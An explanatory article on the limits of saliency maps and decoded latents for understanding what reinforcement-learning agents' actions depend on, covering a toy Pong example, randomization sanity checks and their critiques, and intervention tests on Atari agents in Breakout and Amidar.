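# When decoded images and saliency maps mislead about what an agent's decisions rest on

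## Saliency maps, decoded images and what it means for an action to rest on something

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores each part of a neural network's input for its importance to the output. A decoded image is a picture that one network reconstructs from the internal numbers of another. Researchers use both to find out what an agent's choices depend on. Agents are systems, such as game-playing programs and robots, that repeatedly observe an environment and choose actions.

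Performance alone does not reveal what a system's decisions rest on. A system can do well for a bad reason, which researchers call the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but took its cues from the people around it. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier that relies on a label at the bottom of the picture instead of the object itself. Such a classifier scores well as long as the labels are there. A heatmap that lights up over the label could help its overseers find the problem quickly, before the labels disappear. Overseers of agents want pictures for the same reason, but a picture can look right and still be a poor guide to what drives the action.

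### A Pong player and its parts

The Atari game Pong has three moving objects: a ball, the agent's paddle on one side of the screen and an opponent's paddle on the other. At each step the agent receives an image of the screen and moves its paddle up or down. It chooses its actions using a policy, which Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines as a mapping from the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. In most current agents this mapping is a neural network. The network computes a number called a logit for each available action, and a higher logit makes that action more likely.

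Many agents also compute a value estimate. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the value of a state as the total reward the agent can expect if it follows its current policy from there. In Pong, the value estimate is roughly a forecast of the score. The agent outputs it separately from its choice between up and down.

Between the image and these outputs, the network encodes what it has observed as a latent, an internal vector or array. Some agents also have a world model, a learned model that predicts how the environment will change. It often computes the next latent from the current latent and a candidate action, so the agent can compare the predicted results of moving up and moving down before it does either. Zhu points out that people also use the term for much else, including video generators, but the narrower sense is enough for Pong. A person can't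 learn anything by looking at a latent, which is only a list of numbers, so people want a decoder, a network that turns a latent back into an image.

### How the pictures come about

There are four main families of saliency map:

- Gradient methods compute how fast the output would change if each pixel changed by a tiny amount.
- Perturbation methods blur or cover a patch of the image, run the network again and record how far the output moves.
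- Relevance propagation starts from the output score and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until every pixel has a portion.
- Attention methods display the weights with which the network itself combines different parts of its input.

Saliency methods of every family compute a map for one particular output. Saulières describes a perturbation method that produces one map for an agent's policy and another for its value estimate, and the two can differ. If the caption is only "what the agent looks at", the reader can't tell which map is shown.

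To train a decoder, engineers feed it latents and adjust its weights until its pictures match the frames the latents came from. They can do this while the agent is learning. Zhu gives the examples of PlaNet and Dreamer, world models that learn to reconstruct observations while they learn to predict. Training them to reconstruct observations therefore helps shape their latents. Other agents learn without reconstruction. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) says that the model in MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, predicts only quantities relevant to planning. To see MuZero's latents as pictures, engineers have to fit a decoder afterwards, with the agent's weights frozen.

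Under joint training, the latent may retain a detail because it helps the decoder reconstruct the frame, even if the policy doesn't use it. A decoder trained later may have learned what Pong screens look like so well that it fills in details missing from the latent. In both cases the decoder is trained to reproduce the frame, and how well it does so doesn't depend on whether the policy uses a given detail.

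### Three questions about one picture

Suppose an image decoded from the agent's latent shows a ball. It is easy to confuse whether the ball is in the input, whether one can recover its position from the latent, and whether the action depends on it.

Looking at the screen shows whether the ball is in the input. Recovering it from the latent is more complicated, and *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes between encoding and decodability. A latent encodes a quantity if knowing the latent reduces uncertainty about the quantity, even slightly. The quantity is decodable if some readout from a stated family of models can recover it to within a stated error. Unlike encoding, decodability therefore depends on the kind of readout.

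Their proof that a latent can carry information about something without a readout being able to recover it also applies to Pong. Suppose the latent kept only the square of the ball's height above or below the middle of the screen. It would still carry information about the ball, since a large value would mean that the ball is near the top or bottom edge. But no readout could determine which edge. If both are equally likely, the readout with the smallest squared error places the ball in the middle every time. A missing or misplaced ball in a decoded image is therefore weak evidence that the latent has no information about the ball.

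Successful recovery is also limited as evidence of what a network uses. Researchers often test for a single quantity with a probe, a small model trained to read that quantity from the latent. A review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), cautions that an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. It may be left over from earlier processing and not used by later parts of the network. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes parts of a network that influence the output although probes recover little from them.

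Whether the action depends on the ball is a causal question, so answering it requires an intervention. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues explain why in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), using a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of the left or right arm. In training, the floor is sand whenever the pill is on the left and grass whenever it is on the right. An agent that always reaches the pill may be using either the pill or the floor to choose its direction. Watching it in these mazes can't show which, because both explanations predict the same moves. To find out, the analyst has to move the pill to the other arm without changing the floor.

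In causal notation, P(left | pill on left) is how often the agent goes left in mazes where the pill is on the left. P(left | do(pill on left)) is how often it goes left when the experimenter puts the pill there, whatever the floor. Su and Zhang define a network as using a quantity M if its output distribution under do(M = m1) differs from its output distribution under do(M = m2) for some values m1 and m2.

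An agent's decision basis is the set of features, in the situation or in the agent's internal state, that would change the action if they changed. Whether a feature belongs to this set doesn't depend on what it looks like or how easily someone can read it off.

### The example worked through

In Pong, for example, an agent can play well by watching the opponent's paddle and largely ignoring the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that the program controlling the opponent moves its paddle up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below, so the paddle's height follows the ball's with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) report in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the correlation between the two heights is above 99% and that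 trained agents do learn to rely on the opponent's paddle in this way.

A much simpler player has a latent of two numbers, the ball's height b and the opponent's paddle height e. Both are measured from the middle of the screen, with positive values above it and negative values below. The logit for "up" is 2e, the logit for "down" is always 0, and the value estimate is b, so the probability of moving up is 1 / (1 + exp(−2e)). The table shows an ordinary frame and two interventions on it.

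| Frame | b | e | Logit for "up" | Probability of "up" | Value estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.5 |
| Ball moved down, paddle held | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | −0.5 |
| Paddle moved down, ball held | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 27% | 0.5 |

Moving the ball changes the value estimate but not the action, whereas moving the opponent's paddle makes the agent likely to choose "down" instead of "up". The action therefore depends only on the opponent's paddle position (e).

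The decoded image and the saliency map give a different impression. A perfect decoder outputs a ball at height b and a paddle at height e, and its image matches the screen in every row of the table. A probe for the ball's height makes no errors. A gradient map of the value estimate marks only the ball, because the value changes one for one with b and not at all with e. The decoded image accurately shows what the latent encodes, and the map accurately shows what the value estimate depends on, but a viewer would be wrong to take either as the reason the paddle went up.

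Su and Zhang prove the general point with nearly the same construction, in which a latent holds two independent quantities and a classifier outputs the sign of one of them. Anyone can read the other quantity off the latent without error, but it never affects the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an arithmetic version. A small network receives three numbers and computes three intermediate results: the sum of the first two, the sum of all three, and the third number by itself. Only the sum of all three feeds the output. A probe finds the sum of the first two perfectly, but changing that intermediate result does not change the output.

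Watching ordinary play would not reveal whether the toy player's actions depend on the ball's height or the paddle's. When the ball is at 0.5, the paddle is nearly always close to 0.5 as well, so the player moves up about 73% of the time with the ball at that height and about 27% of the time with the ball at −0.5. The ball's height therefore predicts the action almost as well as the paddle's does, and an intervention is needed to tell which one the action depends on.

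The result also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. If the experimenter moves the ball and lets the game run, the opponent follows the ball, e changes a few frames later, and the agent's action changes with it. The ball then influences the agent indirectly, through the opponent. To separate this from any direct influence, the experimenter has to break the link between ball and opponent. Blüml and colleagues built a version of Pong that does this by freezing the opponent's paddle whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent.

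*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) suggests that agents trained against a paddle that always tracks the ball learn to use that paddle as an extra cue to the ball's position. Relying on this cue does no harm until the opponent changes, but the paper rules these agents out for a demonstration against human players because of it.

In the toy example, a map of the right output would have revealed the problem, because a gradient map of the logit for "up" marks only the opponent's paddle. Maps of real networks are less clear. Blüml and colleagues note that maps for agents trained on Pong highlight the ball and both paddles, which leads viewers to believe that the agent takes all the relevant objects into account.

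Even a clean intervention on a component may change the behaviour without revealing what the component does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. If a real Pong agent follows the opponent's paddle, it may be using the paddle as a stand-in for the ball or simply copying the opponent. Hu and colleagues recommend deriving different predictions from the rival accounts and testing them. An importance score cannot distinguish between such accounts, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* shows with a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. Its two intermediate sums, 3 + 4 and 5 + 2, both equal 7 and receive the same score from a standard gradient method, although they come from different inputs.

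### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to humans, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. People often confuse the two. The toy player's value map is an unfaithful explanation of its moves, but it is highly plausible because a person who plays Pong watches the ball.

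They argue that this combination may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction. An overseer faces the same risk, and is less likely to keep checking after seeing a convincing picture than after seeing a blank or garbled one.

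So, on their account, nobody can judge faithfulness by eye. A person who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need one. An explanation can also help people do better work without being faithful. Their hypothetical example is a system whose heatmap marks random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking maps, and their decisions would improve, even though the maps explained nothing about the model's reasoning.

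Because no one can observe the decision process directly, researchers test explanations indirectly, using proxies that each have their own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the results can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that any explanation simpler than the model loses some information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They suggest that researchers instead ask how faithful a method is, for which models and inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

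## Randomization tests on image classifiers

One such proxy is to destroy what a network has learned and see whether its saliency maps change. A map that reflects the learned weights should change when they are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues built two tests on this idea in 2018, which they called sanity checks. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that saliency maps generally have no ground truth to compare with. Randomization tests are attractive because they don't require knowing what the correct map looks like.

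The original tests used image classifiers, which compute a logit for each class of object rather than for each action. Other researchers later ran the same kind of test on game-playing agents.

### The procedure

The weight randomization test starts with a trained network, one image and the saliency map for one class. In the cascading version, the experimenter replaces the weights of the top layer, which computes the logits, with random numbers, makes a new map and compares it with the original. The experimenter repeats this with each layer below, in order, until no trained weights are left. This shows how much of the network must be randomized before the map changes. In the independent version, the experimenter randomizes one layer at a time while all the others keep their trained weights, to show which layers the map depends on.

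In the label randomization test, the experimenter trains a new network on images whose labels have been shuffled. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, the network can only memorize them. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but the networks did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers compared saliency maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the true labels. A method that gives much the same map for both doesn't show what the properly trained network learned about the relation between images and labels.

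Their largest test used Inception v3, a network trained on the photographs of the ImageNet dataset, which they randomized in 17 stages. They also tested smaller networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. To put a number on how similar two maps were, they used three measures:

- Spearman rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map by score and measures how well the two orders agree. They computed it both with the signs of the scores and with absolute values.
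- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps by their means, their variances and how they vary together.
- The HOG correlation first summarizes the direction of the edges in each part of a map, as a histogram of oriented gradients, and then correlates the summaries.

They used SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, since both suit natural images. To calibrate these metrics, they compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images with pure noise. The average similarities were all within 0.002 of zero, so values well above zero indicate real similarity.

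### Which methods passed

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Grad-CAM weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient for the chosen class, then adds the weighted maps together. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position in the image.

Guided Backpropagation failed the randomization tests. It is a variant of the gradient that produces cleaner pictures and differs only in how it treats ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the unit was active. Guided Backpropagation also requires the gradient arriving from the layer above to be positive, and sets it to zero otherwise. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map pixel by pixel, failed too. All the fine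 detail in the result comes from the Guided Backpropagation map.

In one example, a network had learned to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Its Guided Backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with entirely random weights. This result calls for some caution, because Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed a bug in the original code that kept Guided Backpropagation maps identical even when the early layers were randomized. With their own code, the map still didn't change when they randomized the last layer, so the failure remains, but in a narrower form.

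The label test also showed that visual inspection is a poor way to evaluate saliency maps. For a handwritten zero, the Guided Backpropagation map from a network trained on shuffled labels still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit. An analyst who saw only that map would have no reason to suspect that the network had learned nothing general about digits.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods with an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training data, so changing the weights or labels does not affect its output. Yet its images looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. People often expect a classifier to use an object's outline, so a viewer can easily mistake the edges for an explanation of the predicted class.

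"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also shows how a network's architecture alone can produce edges in a saliency map. In a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, followed by ReLUs and a sum over all positions, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby units are active. Across a uniform region, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter's weights are random.

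### Why some maps barely react to the weights

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that in a random three-layer convolutional network with enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

Guided Backpropagation recovers the image even when the network's filters are random. If a patch of the image is written as a vector y, a unit with filter weights w is active when w · y is positive, so every active filter points at least partly in the direction of y. If the filters are random and many are active, their other components cancel when added together, and the sum is close to a multiple of y. Guided Backpropagation adds up the active filters, each multiplied by a weight from the layer above, but leaves out those with negative weights.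 The sum therefore still points along y, and repeating this for every patch recovers the image. The ordinary gradient keeps the negative weights, which are as common as the positive ones in a random network, so the filters cancel and the map is noise.

Small filters make the image easy to recover. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. When they tested a network whose hidden units each connect to the whole image, Guided Backpropagation produced only noise, even with 4,096 of those units.

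In a trained network the recovery is partial. Trained filters tend to respond to edges and other particular patterns, so patches without them drop out and the map shows the object's contours against a clean background. To test which weights are responsible, Nie and colleagues used VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image classifier. They loaded the trained weights up to the start of the last block of convolutional layers and left the later layers random. The map was almost the same as in the fully trained network. Guided Backpropagation therefore depends mostly on the learned weights of the earlier layers, which determine what parts of the image appear in the map, and hardly at all on those of the later layers, which distinguish between classes.

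They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed nearly the same, so someone relying on it would have seen a clear picture of a panda as the explanation for "busby".

Sixt and colleagues found a different reason why several forms of relevance propagation fail these tests. Many of these methods pass relevance down through the layers in proportion to positive contributions only. Each step then amounts to multiplying the relevance scores by a matrix with no negative entries, and a long chain of such matrices gives nearly the same result whatever the scores at the top layer.

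Suppose, for example, that each layer multiplies two relevance scores by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, (1, 0), and another with all its relevance on the second, (0, 1). After one layer the scores are (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the first unit has 67% of the relevance for one class and 33% for the other. After three layers the scores are (14, 13) and (13, 14), and the shares are 52% and 48%. People rescale maps before displaying them, so the maps for the two classes soon look almost the same. In the limit the product of the matrices has rank one, so it turns every input into a multiple of the same vector.

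To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues put two random sets of relevance scores in at the top and tracked them down through the layers. For all but two of the methods they analyzed, the cosine similarity between the two sets rose to at least 0.99, where 1 means identical direction. One exception was DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. When they removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged as well, which is good evidence that the mixing had prevented convergence.

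They suggest three reasons why few people had noticed. When a map looks odd, it is easy to blame the network. The standard datasets mostly have one object per image, so a map that doesn't depend on the class still marks the right object. And for some applications, it may not matter much that a map is independent of the later layers.

Later work has been more favorable to these methods. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) treats such maps as pictures of the input information that a network uses, not as scores of how much each pixel matters.

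It also notes that researchers have used these methods to find spurious correlations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly attributes many failures to people using a method to answer a question it wasn't designed for. Neither point shows that the maps explain why a network chose one class over another.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld object that the result of a randomization test depends on the task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network's map may highlight the digit. A trained network's map should highlight it too. The two maps are then similar even if the method is perfectly sensitive to the network.

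In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks. If S(x; M) is the map for image x and network M, they compute

Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · P(t | x),

where Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. The original test used only natural tasks, for which the difference in brackets may be small for reasons unrelated to the method.

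They then designed tasks with a known correct map. In one, each image combined two small photographs from different groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. After training, both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, while maps from a random network marked both photographs. Guided Backpropagation passed this test and similar ones made from MNIST.

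This shows that a failure on ordinary ImageNet photographs doesn't prove that a method is insensitive to the network. But it doesn't overturn the findings about the later layers. Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks, whose early layers may have learned to pass on different information, while Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues found that the maps hardly change between classes within one network.

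A second objection concerns methods that multiply the gradient by the input. Integrated Gradients, for example, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image, often black, to the actual image, and then multiplies the average by the difference between the actual image and the baseline. With a black baseline and a digit on a black background, the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape appears in every map.

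In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of multiplying by the input in Integrated Gradients by running the method with and without that step. On an Inception network, the maps without it looked random from the third randomized layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was about half that of the maps with it. With a language model that classified film reviews, both versions changed as soon as randomization began. The researchers recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication.

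The choice of measure can also determine the result. In the same Inception experiment, the rank correlation fell close to zero after the first randomization for both versions, although they were still similar to the originals by SSIM. Sundararajan and Taly found that Integrated Gradients passes the cascading test if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*.

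Binder and colleagues add two objections of their own. The first is that the test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If a method outputs fresh random noise each time, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their good performance may have nothing to do with sensitivity to what the network learned.

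Second, randomizing from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers in such a network, the new logits still correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should then stay partly the same, and a map that changes completely overstates the difference.

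For comparison, they blurred the 30 regions that each method scored highest and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did substantially better than the gradient methods, the reverse of their order in the randomization test. Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek helped invent relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their mathematical points don't depend on it.

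The blurring result is harder to interpret. If a photograph contains one object, blurring its contours will hurt the prediction even if the map would have marked the same contours for any class. Sixt and colleagues also cite a stricter test, in which researchers remove the highest-scoring pixels and retrain the network. In that test, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients both did worse than choosing pixels at random.

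Binder and colleagues agree that changing a network's weights and behaviour should change its explanations. They conclude that the test can be used to judge whether randomization affects a method, but not to rank the methods that pass.

### Attempts at repair

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. The first is to average each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, so that a method's own noise improves its score less. As expected, the gradient methods did worse. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another network, so this noise explains only a small part of the gap.

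Their other version randomizes the whole network and, instead of measuring similarity, calculates how much the map's complexity rises as a fraction of its original value. Complexity means the entropy of a histogram of the map's scores, which is high if the scores are spread evenly over many values. For an edge detector, the rise would be exactly zero because its output doesn't change.

The entropy version changed the order of the methods considerably and ranked Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient. However, purely random maps, which should rank last, sometimes ranked above Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the tests themselves from 0 to 1, based on whether results stay stable under minor disturbances and change under severe ones. Across 16 combinations of networks, data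 and methods, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the entropy version improved on it modestly, scoring between 0.55 and 0.74.

The saliency maps from every method tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree under randomization, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no test. This fits the finding that Guided Backpropagation depends on the early layers, which the repaired tests also randomize.

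### Randomizing language models

Researchers have since applied randomization tests to sparse autoencoders, which are now a common tool for studying language models. A sparse autoencoder learns to represent a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognizable concept. To check this at scale, they have a language model describe when a feature is active, then score how well the description predicts which pieces of text activate it.

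In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 7 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the interpretability scores were similar for the trained and random models, especially the larger ones. As a control, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector in place of every piece of text, and the scores fell to about chance. The scores can therefore be used to distinguish structure from noise, but they less reliably separate learned structure from structure already in the text.

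In the trained models, however, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. The result is therefore evidence against treating the score as proof that a feature reflects something learned, but not against every feature that a sparse autoencoder finds. Heap and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may be describing a random network correctly, since such a network still preserves some of the structure of its input.

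### What a pass or a fail licenses

Failing the test counts against using a method to explain the part of the network that the experimenter randomized. If a map stays the same when the last layer's weights and the predicted class change, it can't explain why the network preferred the class it predicted. Before drawing this conclusion, the experimenter should check that the network's output changed, that the similarity doesn't come from multiplying by the input or discarding signs, and that a correct map would have looked different. A method that fails may still be good enough for a narrower purpose. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where local, low-level features are predictive and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

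A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way. A program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator and printed the noise as a heatmap would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomization for the maps of a new image classifier, but it goes further and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". Passing is even weaker evidence if someone designed the method with the test in mind, as Gupta and Arora (2019) did when they made the maps for different classes compete for pixels and removed the less relevant pixels.

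The toy Pong player's value map would also pass the randomization test, even though it marks only the ball and the player chooses its moves by the opponent's paddle. Replacing the trained weights with random ones would turn the value estimate into an arbitrary mixture of the ball's height and the paddle's, so the map would change.

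## Breakout and Amidar: claims from saliency maps tested by changing the game

Experimenters can directly test what people conclude from a game-playing agent's saliency map, because they control the game. If a map suggests that the agent aims at a gap in a wall, they can move the gap and see whether the agent still aims at it. Randomization tests can't check whether such conclusions are right.

### What maps of Atari agents seemed to show

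In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout until they beat human baseline scores, to find out what strong players rely on. They blurred small patches of the screen and added up the resulting changes in the logits for all actions, whether or not those changes were relevant to the chosen action. They made one map for the policy and another for the value estimate, and turned the maps into videos.

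The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the ball approached, the saliency maps marked little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball, and after the kill shot they marked only the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent and had learned a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent are predictable.

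This explanation fits the maps, but it could also fit different ones. The researchers say that the ball is unmarked before the shot because its path is predictable. After the shot its path is just as predictable, yet the ball is marked, which they explain by saying that neither paddle can affect the outcome any more. Changing the opponent's behaviour would have better tested whether the agent had memorized a routine.

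In Space Invaders, the policy's saliency map highlighted one alien before the agent shot at it, and the value map then highlighted the same alien. The researchers took this as evidence that the agent aims at individual targets instead of spraying shots at dense clusters.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A good way to score is to dig a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball gets above it and bounces between the ceiling and the top bricks. Greydanus and colleagues expected the saliency maps to highlight possible tunnel sites from early in the game. Instead, the far left of the wall lit up suddenly and stayed lit for 70 frames. They concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. But the wall lit up in the value map, and a value estimate can depend on something that has no effect on the action, as with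 the toy Pong player. The result is therefore weak evidence of a change in how the agent chooses its moves.

### The planted hints

Greydanus and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they knew what the saliency maps should show. They took a strong agent and encoded its most probable action in a few pixels at the top of each frame. They trained new agents to copy the strong agent's choices. The "overfit" agents saw these hints, while the control agents saw random values in the same pixels and had to learn from the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human baselines. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly between the groups in all three games.

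They then showed 31 students videos of one overfit agent and one control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Without the maps, 11 students thought the control agent had the more robust strategy and 15 thought the overfit agent did. With the maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 chose the overfit one. Before seeing the maps, 21 students said the overfit agent mainly used the ball, and afterwards 21 said it mainly used the hint pixels.

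The maps probably helped, but the survey had no comparison group that watched the plain videos twice, so some students may have changed their answers simply because they had a second look. Even with the maps, about a quarter of the students preferred the agent that read the answers off the screen.

The experiment is good evidence that the method can find a cue of this kind. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that this is the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps, and that they had inserted the feature themselves. In an earlier workshop version, they described the example as "contrived". The hints were easy to find because they stayed in one place and gave the right action directly. The experiment also tested only whether the maps mark the right place, while claims about aiming or a tunneling mode are about what the agent does with the information there.

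### Forty-six claims

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how often researchers check such claims. They searched 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for agents and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers interpreted the marked areas as what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the behaviour. Only 3 of the claims were backed by further experiments.

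Two of those three claims came from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected that their agents had memorized the games. They placed an extra pellet next to a path that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned a triangular formation of ships upside down in Space Invaders. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had in training, and failed to clear the ships. The third claim was that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had not learned to surface for air. Rupprecht and colleagues ran more games and found that suffocation was its main cause of death.

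Eight of the claims came from Greydanus and colleagues' study of strong agents, and none of them had a follow-up experiment. Another 17 of the 46 came from a single paper by Yang and colleagues, so the survey describes the habits of a few research groups better than those of the whole field.

Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear what observation could disprove some of the claims. One is that an agent in the racing game Enduro "celebrates in advance" when it has almost passed enough cars. Another is that an agent in Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

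They recommend stating claims in a fixed form:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}.

For Breakout, the claim becomes that the bricks are salient (X), so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel (R), resulting in moves that send the ball towards it (B). Written this way, the claim also applies to tunnels in other places. The wording also separates what the map shows (X) from what the viewer infers (R and B).

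### Changing the game instead of the pixels

A saliency method already intervenes in a sense, but on the image. An Atari game's program keeps a game state, which includes the positions of the ball, the paddle and every brick. It draws the screen from that state, and the agent's network uses the screen to select an action. Blurring the ball changes the screen but not the ball's position in the game state. The game could never have drawn the blurred image, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to its behaviour in real play. If the experimenter moves the ball in the game state, the program draws a normal screen with the ball in its new place.

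Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what they change:

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concepts of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Blurring a patch of the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the brick wall |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Change | Teleporting the player |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that unintentionally changes something else that matters. Whether an intervention preserves the semantics depends on the concepts in the claim. For example, mirroring a wall with a tunnel on the left keeps the tunnel but moves it to the right. The analyst chooses whether the tunnel's presence or its position counts, but the agent may have learned the other one.

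The tests used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that an experimenter can pause, edit and resume. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) built it because the standard Atari environment allows very little of this. To check it, they trained agents with three algorithms, ten times each, on the original and rewritten versions of each game, and found broadly similar performance.

Atrey and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and Amidar. They tested gradient maps, the perturbation maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and object saliency maps, which are made by covering one object at a time with the background colour. They measured an object's saliency as the average score in a box around it.

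### The Breakout tunnel

In the starting frame, the saliency map was bright over a gap in the wall, which looks like evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. If it does, the bright region should move with the gap.

They mirrored the wall from left to right. This also changes where the gap is relative to the ball and paddle, so in another version they mirrored all three together. The saliency pattern around the gap did not persist in either version. They then slid the wall sideways by different amounts. The gap became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle on the far left, and the saliency still depended on the gap's location. Neither the gap itself nor its position relative to the ball and paddle could explain the bright patch in the original frame.

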